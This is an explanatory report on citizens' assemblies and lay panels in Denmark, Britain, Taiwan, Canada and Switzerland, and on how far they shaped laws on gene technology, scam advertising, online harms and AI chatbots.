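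A conference in May 2003 dealt with environmental economics, which puts a price on things such as clean air so that a government can compare the costs and benefits of a policy. Many environmentalists object to this. The conference followed the usual procedure, which Blok (2007) describes in *Experts on public trial*. The organizers recruited 14 to 16 citizens from varied social and demographic backgrounds and assembled a planning committee of six to eight specialists to keep a balance between disciplines. A writer, often a science journalist, prepared an introduction to the subject, which the citizens received once the committee had approved it. The panel then met for two preparatory weekends, drafted its own questions and chose experts from the committee's suggestions.

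The conference lasted four days. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, the experts answered the panel's questions in public while two professional moderators kept the exchange fair. The panel then withdrew to write its report, and on the last day read it aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. The Board sent the report to politicians and others with a stake in the subject. Perko (2025) stresses that such panels seek consensus and do not vote or bargain. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, can usually adopt a recommendation that a fifth of its members oppose.

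A panel this small cannot represent the population. If a plain lottery filled 15 seats, a minority making up 12% of the population would get no seat about 15% of the time, compared with 0.6% in an assembly of 40. The Danish case for lay panels rested instead on ideas that Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, trace to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, who thought that ordinary people knew more than scholars about practical life in a community. On this view, a lay person can consider the good of society as a whole, while an expert has a field to defend. The argument depends heavily on a shared language and culture, and Horst and Irwin warn that it can look exclusionary to people from other backgrounds.

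The citizens had real control over the questions, but the specialists on the planning committee vetted the citizens' reading material and the experts they could call. The panel's private discussions left no record, so outsiders could not tell how it reached agreement. In 2003 the experts included critics of environmental economics, which mattered a good deal. The economists had to justify methods they normally took for granted, and Blok found that they made a poor impression. Blok suggests this was because they had not reflected on their own values.

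### The 1987 panel on gene technology

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. At the time, parliament was considering a biotechnology research programme worth 500 million kroner over four years. In the usual account, parliament listened to the panel and decided not to fund genetic work on animals.

The parliamentary papers support only part of this. In the debate of 21 May 1987, recorded in Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, a member of a small left-wing party, brought up the conference that the Board had just held. She said the participants disagreed about gene technology but all had doubts after meeting so many unanswered questions and so much confusion among researchers and industry representatives. She wanted a proper public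 debate before the state paid for the research, and her party opposed the programme. She did not mention any advice from the panel about animals.

The programme excluded genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals. But the exclusion was already in the committee report of 7 May, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), which allowed experiments on higher animals only at the cell level. The panel may not have met by then. In the debate two weeks later, the Social Democrat Jytte Hilden welcomed the exclusion and attributed it partly to the time parliament had taken to discuss the programme. She also described countless public meetings at which audiences feared that scientists would create "fantasy animals".

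Parliament was already cautious about gene technology a year before the conference. As environment minister, Christensen (1988) reported in *Redegørelse af 14/1 87 om loven om miljø og genteknologi* that practically every party had backed a law on the subject in the spring of 1986. The law normally required an environmental assessment before anyone used the technology. In the same statement, less than a year after the conference, Christensen proposed simpler rules for large-scale trials, partly in response to industry complaints. The panel therefore probably strengthened a position that many politicians already held, but it did not stop the government from trying to loosen other rules soon afterwards.

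The amended programme shows that parliament wanted more public debate. It put the Board in charge of 3 million kroner for information and technology assessment in 1987, with 6 million promised for 1988.

### How much influence the panels had

Other claims about the panels' influence have the same problem. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. Visscher credits the panels with inspiring a ban on DNA testing by employers and medical insurers. The panels may well have contributed to both measures, but each could also have had other causes.

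Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. He concluded that participation can support existing decision-making but not replace it. Legislators know better than anyone what changed their minds, but they also have a reason to say that they listen to citizens.

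Horst and Irwin, writing more than two decades after the first conference, are more sceptical. They found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy, although admirers abroad wrote as if this happened routinely. In their view, the Board still mattered, mainly because it kept up a national ideal of settling questions through common debate, which is close to the role that Lafont would give mini-publics. This is a reasonable point about Danish political culture, but it makes success difficult to measure and is unlikely to persuade a minister looking for savings.

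The 2003 conference gave parliament less to act on than the one in 1987. After the 1987 conference, politicians who worried about genetic work on animals could exclude it from a single research programme. The doubts raised in 2003 concerned a method that economists apply to many different policies, so politicians had nothing as simple to vote on. The clearest result was that the economists lost the argument in front of the panel. When Horst and Irwin wrote, the most recent conference had been held in 2005 as part of a European project with outside funding, and the Board had no plans for another.

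The format also works differently from country to country. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compare conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. In Denmark, where governments tend to draw outside groups into policymaking, the panel became part of that process. The French government used its panel more as a management tool, and in the United States the conference served mainly as advocacy. Copying the Danish format does not by itself give a panel a link to parliament.

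### Britain's open debate

In the summer of 2003, Britain tried a much more open method with *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government paid for it and an independent board ran it. Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and 54% of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

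People with strong views had the most reason to take part. When the psychologist Nick Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed a representative sample around the same time, 36% opposed genetically modified food, 13% supported it and most of the others took neither side. The organizers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people for small discussion groups. These people started out less certain but became more concerned about the risks as they learned more. The open debate therefore exaggerated the public's opposition, though it may have been right about which way opinion leaned. In 2004 the government decided to judge each crop separately instead of banning them all.

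A Danish panel was less exposed to this kind of self-selection because the organizers balanced its membership, but it included only 15 people. Neither method gives a government a reliable measure of public opinion, and the Danish organizers never claimed that theirs did.

### How the Board lost its grant

The Board first came close to closing in 2002, but it survived with less money. In a New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked official "arbiters of taste" and warned of a tyranny of experts. According to Horst and Irwin, his government's list of committees to abolish originally included the Board, even though the Board existed partly to let lay people challenge experts.

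On 15 November 2011, all the parties in parliament agreed to end the Board's grant as part of a budget deal. The deal raised the research reserve, a pot of public money for research, by 300 million kroner to 986 million for 2012, and the money from the grant covered 3.5% of the increase. The bill to repeal the Board's Act followed eleven weeks later.

Research minister Østergaard told parliament that the closure was a matter of financial priorities (Østergaard, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). In a second reply, he added that it implied no criticism of the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). The Board's foreign colleagues had protested within three days of the deal in EPTA's *Open letter to be given to all members of the Danish Parliament* (2011), and Klüver (2011) pointed to a *Nature* editorial that criticized the decision.

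The saving was too small to fully explain why nobody in parliament defended the Board. EPTA's comparative table gives a political reason. Danish politics had split more sharply into left and right over the previous ten years, the parties talked to each other less, and they had less use for independent assessments. Parliament's demand for hearings had fallen markedly in the last five years.

The Act protected the Board's choice of topics and limited the minister's choice of members, but neither protection helped once the parties stopped the grant. They could do this without criticising a report or dismissing a member for writing it. Because parliament approved the money one year at a time, the grant could lapse while the Act was still in force, and parliament debated repeal only after the Board's fate had been decided. A grant fixed for several years would have made the parties debate the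 Board's merits first, but since they all favoured closing it, they would probably have done so anyway. Their decision was partly defensible, since elected politicians need not keep buying advice they have stopped using. But part of the Board's job was to inform the public, and falling demand from politicians is a poor measure of how well it did that.

On 20 June 2012 the Board's work passed to a private non-profit foundation with almost the same name. The ministry planned to contribute some start-up capital, but the foundation then had to compete for commissions, and the national budget set aside no money for it. EPTA's table put its expected turnover at about 9 million kroner a year, from clients such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. According to Participedia, the foundation still uses consensus conferences. In 2026 the Danish Board of Technology's website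 advertises moderation, project management and policy recommendations as services, alongside projects on democracy, technology and climate.

The foundation planned rules to keep each project independent of its funders. Such rules can protect a panel's findings, but the panel still needs someone willing to pay for it. The old Board could use its grant to convene a panel on a subject that no ministry or company wished to discuss.

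## Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertising

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met in online groups for an afternoon to discuss how large platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods. On 12 July the legislature passed a law requiring those platforms to check who pays for their advertisements. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, says the law came from the participants' ideas. The government was already working on several of the law's main measures before the participants met, which may be partly why uptake looks much faster than in the Danish cases.

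### The scam advertisements

In 2023, criminal groups were buying social media advertisements in which famous people appeared to recommend investments. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the people they impersonated included Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Between January 2023 and July 2024, police ordered platforms to take down 140,000 fake advertisements, over 90% of them videos on Facebook and YouTube. The Taipei Times (2024) also reported that one syndicate spent NT$250 million (about US$8 million) on such advertisements in a year and a half. Its annual spending was about four times what the government spent in 2023 on warning the public about fraud.

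A 2023 law already required platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products, according to a Reuters investigation in Carrier Management (2025). Meta, which owns Facebook, asked for more time and then did too little to satisfy the regulators. Police could also fine a platform NT$120,000 for each fraudulent investment advertisement that it left up for more than 24 hours after a warning.

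The Ministry of Digital Affairs took much of the blame. On 7 March 2024, an opposition legislator told Tang that the ministry had failed to curb fraud and that cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Tang replied that generative AI now let one person impersonate more than a hundred others at a time. Legislators also ordered the ministry to report on fraud every quarter, citing an online poll in which 81% of respondents were dissatisfied with the ministry. The ministry reprinted the order in its first quarterly report, *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024).

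### One afternoon in 44 groups

The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the assembly with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The organizers texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers from 111, a short code reserved for official messages, so that people could tell the invitation from a scam. They received 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9% of the numbers texted, some of which may not have been in use. They selected participants from the respondents by gender, age and place of residence. The figures come from the ministry's full report, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

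Participants received reading material that seven specialists had reviewed, and watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. Stanford's software then divided them into groups of about ten. It timed the speakers, prompted quiet participants to speak and transcribed the discussion. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts, and another AI program combined the groups' proposals the same day. Tang stresses that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could advance.

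Tang calls this event an "alignment assembly". The Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organization, used the name for a programme that the ministry joined in May 2023 along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. An alignment assembly asks members of the public what they want from AI, so that governments or developers can act on the answers. The name does not imply a particular format.

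The Taiwanese event was a deliberative poll, with a survey before and after the discussion and no jointly written report. It took one afternoon, while an in-person assembly often takes several weekends, but the online format allowed far more people to take part. A simple random sample of 447 has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 15 for an assembly of 40.

However, that figure makes the Taiwanese sample look better than it was. The sample was large, but it left out most people with little schooling. Some 88% of participants had a college degree or more, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with a target of 54%. Tang says that the selection matched the population in education, occupation, gender and residence, but the ministry's report does not list education among the criteria. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital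 industries, some of whom the organizers had recruited separately through companies and social networks.

### What the participants supported

The assembly's official subject was how platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", and fraudulent advertising was only one part of that. The ministry's report gives the participants' views on 17 statements, which they rated from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as agreement. The figures for agreement before the discussion are calculated from the changes the ministry reported.

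| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm information integrity through misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that violate the standards should stop operating until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
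| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Agreement fell on 14 of the 17 statements, usually by a few points. Most participants arrived in favour of nearly everything, and some became more cautious after hearing objections, so the drop doesn't mean the discussion failed. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Tang published by the legal website Lawfare in October 2026, opens with the argument that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular rules. On the statement about algorithms, for example, an ordinary poll would have found overwhelming support for disclosure, but that support fell by a third during an afternoon of discussion.

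The survey could not settle the first question on the agenda, whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision, because at least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, correctly reports that about 85% supported stronger self-regulation, but it would be equally correct to report that a large majority supported government supervision.

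Tang, who has since joined Landemore in proposing a global citizens' assembly on AI, tells a simpler story. In Tang's account, the participants put forward three measures:

- Platforms should label advertisements without a digital signature as probable scams.
- A platform should be liable for the full loss when someone falls for an unsolicited deepfake.
- The government should slow down the connection to a platform that refuses to comply, without censoring what people post there.

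Tang says that more than 85% of the participants were happy with this bundle and that the rest could live with it. But the published survey doesn't show that 85% supported these three measures. None of them is among the 17 statements in the ministry's report, where the figures near 85% are for broader statements about fines and responsibility. The participants may well have discussed the measures in their groups. Four days after the event, Tang told visiting students that the participants favoured digital signatures for advertisers and more oversight of large platforms, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*.

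### What the law adopted

Tang links the assembly to two laws. The legislature amended the Electronic Signatures Act in May 2024, which fits Tang's remark that a law followed within two months. The more important law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, took longer. The cabinet approved the bill 47 days after the assembly, on 9 May, and the legislature passed it 111 days after the assembly, on 12 July, as Chung (2024) reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*.

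Platforms must now verify and disclose who is behind an advertisement. Tang had wanted every advertiser to use a digital signature, a code that a government-approved authority issues to a person or company after checking their identity. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' detailed rules, *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, are looser. An advertiser who sends a copy of an identity document can confirm it with a digital signature, a one-time password, a matching bank account or a video call, among other methods. Tang had told the students that fraudsters could easily get around photo identification and even video checks.

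According to Tang, a platform becomes jointly liable only if it leaves up an unsigned advertisement after someone has flagged it as a scam. If the victims lose 7 million, the platform owes the same 7 million. Platforms have 24 hours to act on a warning from the police or another authority. Fines for missing that deadline run from NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, and up to NT$100 million for severe breaches, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

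The cabinet's bill also let the government limit a platform's bandwidth after a severe breach, much as Tang describes. But it also let the government block the platform altogether, which is hard to reconcile with Tang's promise not to censor. Chin adds in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* that foreign platforms would need a legal representative in Taiwan. The duties apply only to large platforms. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*, officials consider how easily scammers can advertise on a platform and whether more than 5% of the population, or about 1.2 million people, visit it each month.

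### How much came from the assembly

The participants did not invent verification, since the 2023 law already required it for financial advertisers. The 2024 act extended it to all advertisers. Two weeks before the assembly, Tang urged legislators to pass the amendments on electronic signatures and told them that authority over advertising platforms would move to the digital ministry. Four days after the assembly, Tang could already tell the students which websites the fraud bill would leave out, including Wikipedia. By late April the ministries had discussed the bill, according to an internal report by the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

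The assembly may have had more influence on liability and bandwidth limits, since Tang mentioned neither when describing the government's plans in March, and a month is enough time to add a clause to a bill. However, the ministry's report on the assembly, published while the bill was still a draft, says only that the bill matched public expectations. Liu's case record, last revised five months after the act passed, describes changes in the participants' knowledge and opinions but mentions neither law. The clearest direct result was a meeting on 17 April, at which the ministry discussed the participants' concerns with international AI companies. The companies responded positively to submitting their language models to the ministry's new evaluation centre.

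The assembly probably strengthened the case for a bill that the government already wanted. Conditions were unusually good. The public was angry, and the bill had broad support across the parties. The ministry that convened the assembly was about to take charge of the platforms and could help draft the law, although the Executive Yuan's cabinet statement *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024) names the interior ministry as the lead. The participants considered a broad question, but the bill dealt with the narrower problem of people who pay to spread a message under a false name, so Tang could argue that the government was regulating advertisers and leaving ordinary speech alone.

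The Danish Board had no such partner in government, but it chose its own subjects. In Taiwan, a ministry under heavy criticism chose the subject, paid for the event, published the results and then cited them to support the government's bill. The universities that ran the discussion gave it some independence, but they did not decide what the ministry would say about it afterwards.

### What happened to fraud

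The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Tang has said "the problem is solved", referring to the deepfake advertisements. Some independent evidence supports a large effect. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that when a reporter tried to buy scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025, Taiwan and Singapore were off limits because both require verification.

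Meta's internal documents suggest that verification explains only part of the fall. In the company's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in countries where it applied. This figure may reflect a broader measure and a shorter period than the ministry's, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Taiwan also built an AI system to scan advertisements and a website where people can report them. The penalties seem to have mattered a great deal. Regulators told Meta it would be fined US$180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company then hurried to comply. In 2025 the government fined it about US$590,000 for four violations.

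Fraud has been harder to reduce than one type of advertisement. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* cites a report by *CommonWealth Magazine* that victims were losing NT$400 million a day, with 70% of the losses tied to Facebook. Police data in Mashdigi are more encouraging, showing that fake-investment cases and the losses from them have both fallen by over 70% since August 2024. But as of July 2026, officials were still sending platforms more than 20,000 removal notices a month, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. These notices cover all kinds of fraudulent content, and easy reporting increases their number, but the problem evidently persists.

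Some of the harm also moved abroad, because when the new rules blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often to users in other countries. The company recovered much of the lost revenue. Its staff concluded that verification would mostly move the scams elsewhere unless every country enforced it.

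## Canada's assemblies that recommended a digital regulator

Between 2020 and 2022, three citizens' assemblies in Canada, with members chosen by lottery, studied how the federal government should regulate digital platforms. The first and third recommended an independent regulator with legal powers that the assemblies lacked. The government proposed a similar body in a 2024 bill, which died, and again in a 2026 bill, which Parliament is still considering. The first two Canadian assemblies began outside government, unlike in Taiwan, where the ministry that convened the public also helped write the law.

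### Ninety people over three years

The Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, convened the assemblies as part of the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, a temporary panel of experts with no legal powers. MASS LBP, a company that specializes in assemblies, ran the meetings. The Department of Canadian Heritage, the ministry responsible for culture and online harms, shared the cost with the McConnell Foundation. The project had no formal link to the legislative process.

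For each of the first two assemblies, the organizers invited 12,500 randomly selected households. Just over 600 people volunteered each time, about 5%, which is at the high end for such lotteries. The organizers then drew 42 members, balancing gender, age, region, language and Indigenous identity, but set no quotas for income or education. Each of the three northern territories got a seat in the first assembly, so the territories held 7% of the seats with about 0.3% of the population.

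The first assembly met online because of the pandemic, and three members withdrew. The others each spent 43 hours in 18 meetings between September and December 2020, and heard from more than a dozen experts and from senior representatives of Google and Facebook. They unanimously endorsed 33 recommendations, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2021). These included a platform regulator, compliance audits and an online court for complaints. The second assembly considered whether people who knowingly spread harmful disinformation should face penalties, and made 27 recommendations in January 2022 (Public Policy Forum, 2022).

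The third assembly had a different origin. In the summer of 2021 the government published a plan for regulating platforms, which met strong opposition. The heritage minister, Pablo Rodriguez, then appointed a group of experts to advise on a new plan and asked for another assembly to review the experts' suggestions. The Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022) reports that 45 people met for 45 hours in May and June 2022, including five days in Ottawa. They heard from officials, academics, the companies, and civil liberties and anti-hate groups. Rodriguez told them over dinner that he would read their recommendations closely, but this did not commit him to responding.

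The third assembly also endorsed its 43 recommendations unanimously, but this confirms the earlier results less strongly than it seems to. Of its 45 members, 39 had served before, and the other six had volunteered for the earlier assemblies without being chosen. A new lottery would have better tested whether other Canadians would reach the same conclusions.

### The regulator they asked for

The third assembly recommended a Digital Services Regulator, at arm's length from government, to set and enforce safety standards. The regulator would be able to fine companies, refer cases to the police and, as a last resort, stop a service involved in extensive criminal activity from operating in Canada. The members also urged the government to consider making company directors liable for failures, as they are in finance.

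Peter MacLeod, who chaired all three assemblies, describes the regulator as an independent watchdog modelled on agencies for finance and telecommunications. His account is in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues.

Alongside the regulator, an ombudsperson's office would track complaints, publish reports on them and help people seek redress. A dispute about a post would go first to an adjudicator whom the platforms paid but did not control, then to mediation, and finally to an online court under the regulator. People could use this process if a post had harmed them or if they thought a platform had wrongly restricted one of their own posts.

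The assemblies wanted platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank content, especially news, political discussion and advertising. Independent auditors would check whether the rankings favoured disinformation, hate speech or extremism. In Taiwan, support for disclosing algorithms fell by a third during one afternoon of discussion. The Canadians deliberated for far longer and still asked for disclosure, but they worked by consensus rather than yes-or-no votes, so it is unclear how many of them had doubts.

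One member, the former software developer Fauzia Bajwa, supported the regulator but warned that large technology companies could capture it through their lobbying power and the movement of staff between industry and government. She argued that a strong regulator would not be enough unless competition law also reduced the companies' power.

### What the government proposed in 2024

The government introduced the Online Harms Bill, C-63, on 26 February 2024, about three years after the first assembly reported. The bill would have created a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media. Its members would have worked full time for renewable terms of up to five years, according to Tech Newsday's *The powerful Digital Safety Commission* (2024). The Commission could have summoned witnesses, taken evidence under oath and demanded any documents it considered necessary. It could also have issued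 compliance orders, imposed penalties and given accredited researchers access to platforms' data. The federal cabinet would have appointed the members and could have charged the platforms for the Commission's costs.

Much of the bill matched what the assemblies wanted, including a regulator with investigative powers, a separate ombudsperson, and a duty on platforms to act responsibly by reducing the risk of harm. It only partly met the request for transparency, since platforms would have published safety plans and opened some data to researchers without having to explain to the public how their rankings work. The regulator would also not have been fully independent, because its members would have depended on the cabinet for a second term.

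### Where the ideas came from

MacLeod writes that the government incorporated many of the assemblies' recommendations and drew heavily on the first assembly. He knows the process well, but he also has an interest in its success, and his essay gets the bill's number wrong. Any resemblance between the recommendations and the bill is also weak evidence that the assemblies influenced it, because the experts who advised the government were recommending similar things.

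The third assembly, for example, recommended a "duty to act responsibly", and C-63 contained a duty with that name, but the members didn't invent it. On 11 June 2022, before the members wrote their recommendations, the organizers asked them what such a duty could include. Five days later, a member of the think tank's expert panel told them that it was the central idea of the panel's own proposals. The members did consider the duty and endorse it, and that endorsement has some value.

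Some experts advised both the assembly and the government. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University who studies technology and democracy, co-chaired the think tank's panel, served in the government's expert group and spoke to the third assembly. He also helped write the panel's second report, *How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users* (Anderson, Chun and colleagues, 2022). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who co-chaired the government's expert group, also addressed the assembly. If a minister adopted an idea that both the experts and the citizens supported, nobody outside the ministry could tell whose support had influenced the decision.

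The first assembly is more likely to have influenced the government because it called for a regulator before the government published its 2021 plan. But the think tank's panel published its own plan for regulation in the same month as the assembly. The assemblies' most likely effect was to reassure ministers that ordinary people, after weeks of study, could accept what the experts proposed.

### How the bill died

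Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, when he announced that he would resign. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and government bills that have not passed, including C-63, lapse. Parliament had never voted to reject the regulator. A written reply to the assemblies would not have saved the bill. But the government had turned the idea into a detailed legal text, which made it much easier for the next government to revive.

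### Owen's advice on AI

The new government appointed an AI Strategy Task Force and asked Owen to advise it on safety and public trust. In his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) recommended bringing back the Online Harms Act and extending it to AI. He thought this would be quicker than writing a general AI law, though he accepted that Canada might eventually need one.

Under Owen's plan, a Digital Safety Commission would oversee social media and consumer AI products. It could demand data, audit algorithms and order companies to correct problems. AI companies would have to assess and reduce serious risks before and after releasing a system, and chatbots would need procedures for users in crisis. He also proposes that a revised privacy law require labels on AI-generated content and human review of important automated decisions.

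Owen argues that if people don't trust AI systems, they need to be able to trust the institutions that govern them. He cites a poll in which 85% of Canadians wanted government oversight of AI. The poll is good evidence that Canadians want some oversight, but it doesn't show that they would trust this particular commission.

Two of Owen's proposals concern the public more directly. The first is an ombudsperson for AI and digital safety inside the Commission. The third assembly had wanted that office to stand alongside the regulator, where it could probably criticize the regulator's handling of complaints more easily. The second is a legal requirement to consult the public, which could include standing citizens' assemblies that let people reconsider the rules as the technology changes. The third assembly had similarly asked for citizen committees to help update laws and company policies.

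### The 2026 bill and AI chatbots

On 10 June 2026, less than five months after Owen's report, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Like C-63, it would create a Digital Safety Commission and cover the same seven categories of harmful content, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*. The most prominent addition is a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, though the Commission could exempt platforms that protect children well enough.

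Unlike C-63, the new bill covers AI chatbots. Their operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content or behaves harmfully, and have measures ready for users in crisis. They would also have to protect children and publish safety plans.

The definition of a chatbot service in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers only services that are publicly accessible in Canada, hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship with a user. A general-purpose assistant could qualify, but a program that screens job applicants or a frontier model that a company uses only internally would not. The Commission would therefore deal mainly with harm to people who use chatbots and social media. It would not be a general AI safety regulator with the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

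The Commission could inspect companies, audit them and order them to comply. The maximum penalty would be $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, the Western Standard reported. Cabinet would appoint the members and choose the chair, according to Mondaq. The bill funds the Commission with public money and allows regulations to recover its costs.

C-34 is further from the assemblies' proposals on public participation and redress than its predecessor was. Its table of contents lists neither an ombudsperson nor a standing citizens' assembly. People could complain to the Commission about sexual content involving children and intimate images shared without consent, but the procedure doesn't cover complaints that a platform wrongly removed a political post. The public could also make submissions about companies' safety measures and comment on draft regulations.

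Critics have also questioned how much the bill leaves undecided. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that it leaves to cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist. Some delegation is unavoidable, but delegating this much makes the choice of commission members more important. In November, the digital rights group OpenMedia asked the House of Commons heritage committee to strengthen the Commission's independence (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

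As of 5 December 2026, the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version of the bill will probably pass. Laidlaw has asked the committee to require that safety plans explicitly address recommendation algorithms, which would bring the bill closer to what the assemblies wanted on transparency.

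### Advice without a reply

The government has acknowledged the assemblies only in general terms. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists citizens' assemblies on democratic expression and on protecting young people online among the consultations that "informed the proposed approach", but it doesn't connect any recommendation to any part of the bill. The third assembly, for example, wanted users to own their data. Ministers may have had good reasons to leave that out of an online safety law, and a published response could have given those reasons so that assembly members or anyone else could challenge them.

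MacLeod concludes that assemblies on technology need a clear route from recommendations to government action. An assembly disbands after it reports, so others have to keep making its case. In Canada, experts did much of this work. Owen and Laidlaw both testified on C-34 more than four years after speaking to the third assembly. They have helped keep the idea of a regulator under discussion, but they have no duty to defend the citizens' other proposals or to preserve the details.

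In the same collection of essays, Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext and promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a more direct route taken in Paris. The city wrote its permanent citizens' assembly into the council's rules in 2021. During the 2023–24 cycle, members met three times with politicians and civil servants to turn 43 ideas about homelessness into a bill with 20 measures. Members had to drop or combine many of their ideas, but they took part in the discussions about why. They approved the final text unanimously, and the council adopted it in July 2024. The model may not transfer well to federal AI law, because a city council can act more easily than a national parliament.

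Working outside government also has advantages. The Canadian think tank could choose its own subject, and its first assembly could say plainly that the government had been too slow. An outside convener can't force ministers to respond, but it can ask them to commit to responding before it sends the invitations. If they refuse, it can tell potential members, though fewer may then volunteer.

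## Assemblies on AI in Switzerland, Snohomish County and Ireland

Between September 2024 and June 2026, panels of ordinary residents met to discuss AI in Ireland, Switzerland and Snohomish County, Washington. A patients' organization convened the Irish panel and a university convened the Swiss one, so both relied on governments to act on their recommendations. The Snohomish County Council backed its county's panel and could turn the recommendations into county law.

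### Who took part in the Swiss assembly

The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, held its assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specializes in sortition, designed and ran the meetings. The AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for them, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

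The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Each person received a letter asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI, where they could also volunteer for the assembly. About 10% (734 people) answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. That is 2.5% of the people invited, near the bottom of the usual range. The organizers then drew 40 members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted to bring the panel close to targets for age, sex, education and political position.

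Because the organizers surveyed people before choosing among them, they could measure some of the self-selection that usually stays hidden.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Political position 0–3 (left) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political position 8–10 (right) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Resident in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

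The figures on political position exclude people who didn't give one. University graduates volunteered more often than others, and the lottery more than corrected for this. It did less to correct the shortage of people on the right, who made up only three of the 37 members who gave a position (8.1%). The members were still centrist on average. People in Vaud, where EPFL is, may have volunteered more often because they lived nearby. Jura got eight seats to Vaud's nine, although it has less than a tenth of Vaud's population. The organizers attributed this to refusals, replacements and chance.

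All these comparisons cover only people who answered the questionnaire, and nine out of ten recipients did not. The organizers suspect that the subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. The questionnaire also asked for opinions of AI, but the organizers did not publish a comparison of the three groups' answers. Among all respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative, but the 40 members may have started from a different split. On average, the members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. Changes like this are why Lafont doubts that members still mirror the public after deliberating.

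### Four days and 20 proposals

The members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on ground rules and heard Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explain how AI works and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Two national parliamentarians, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and data security with them. After more talks on the second day, the members identified the issues that mattered to them and held a preference vote, which left eight groups of issues.

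They cut these to five on the third day, mostly by merging them, and split into five working groups to set one or two objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted when they had to choose between proposals. The organizers edited the text on a large screen while the members watched.

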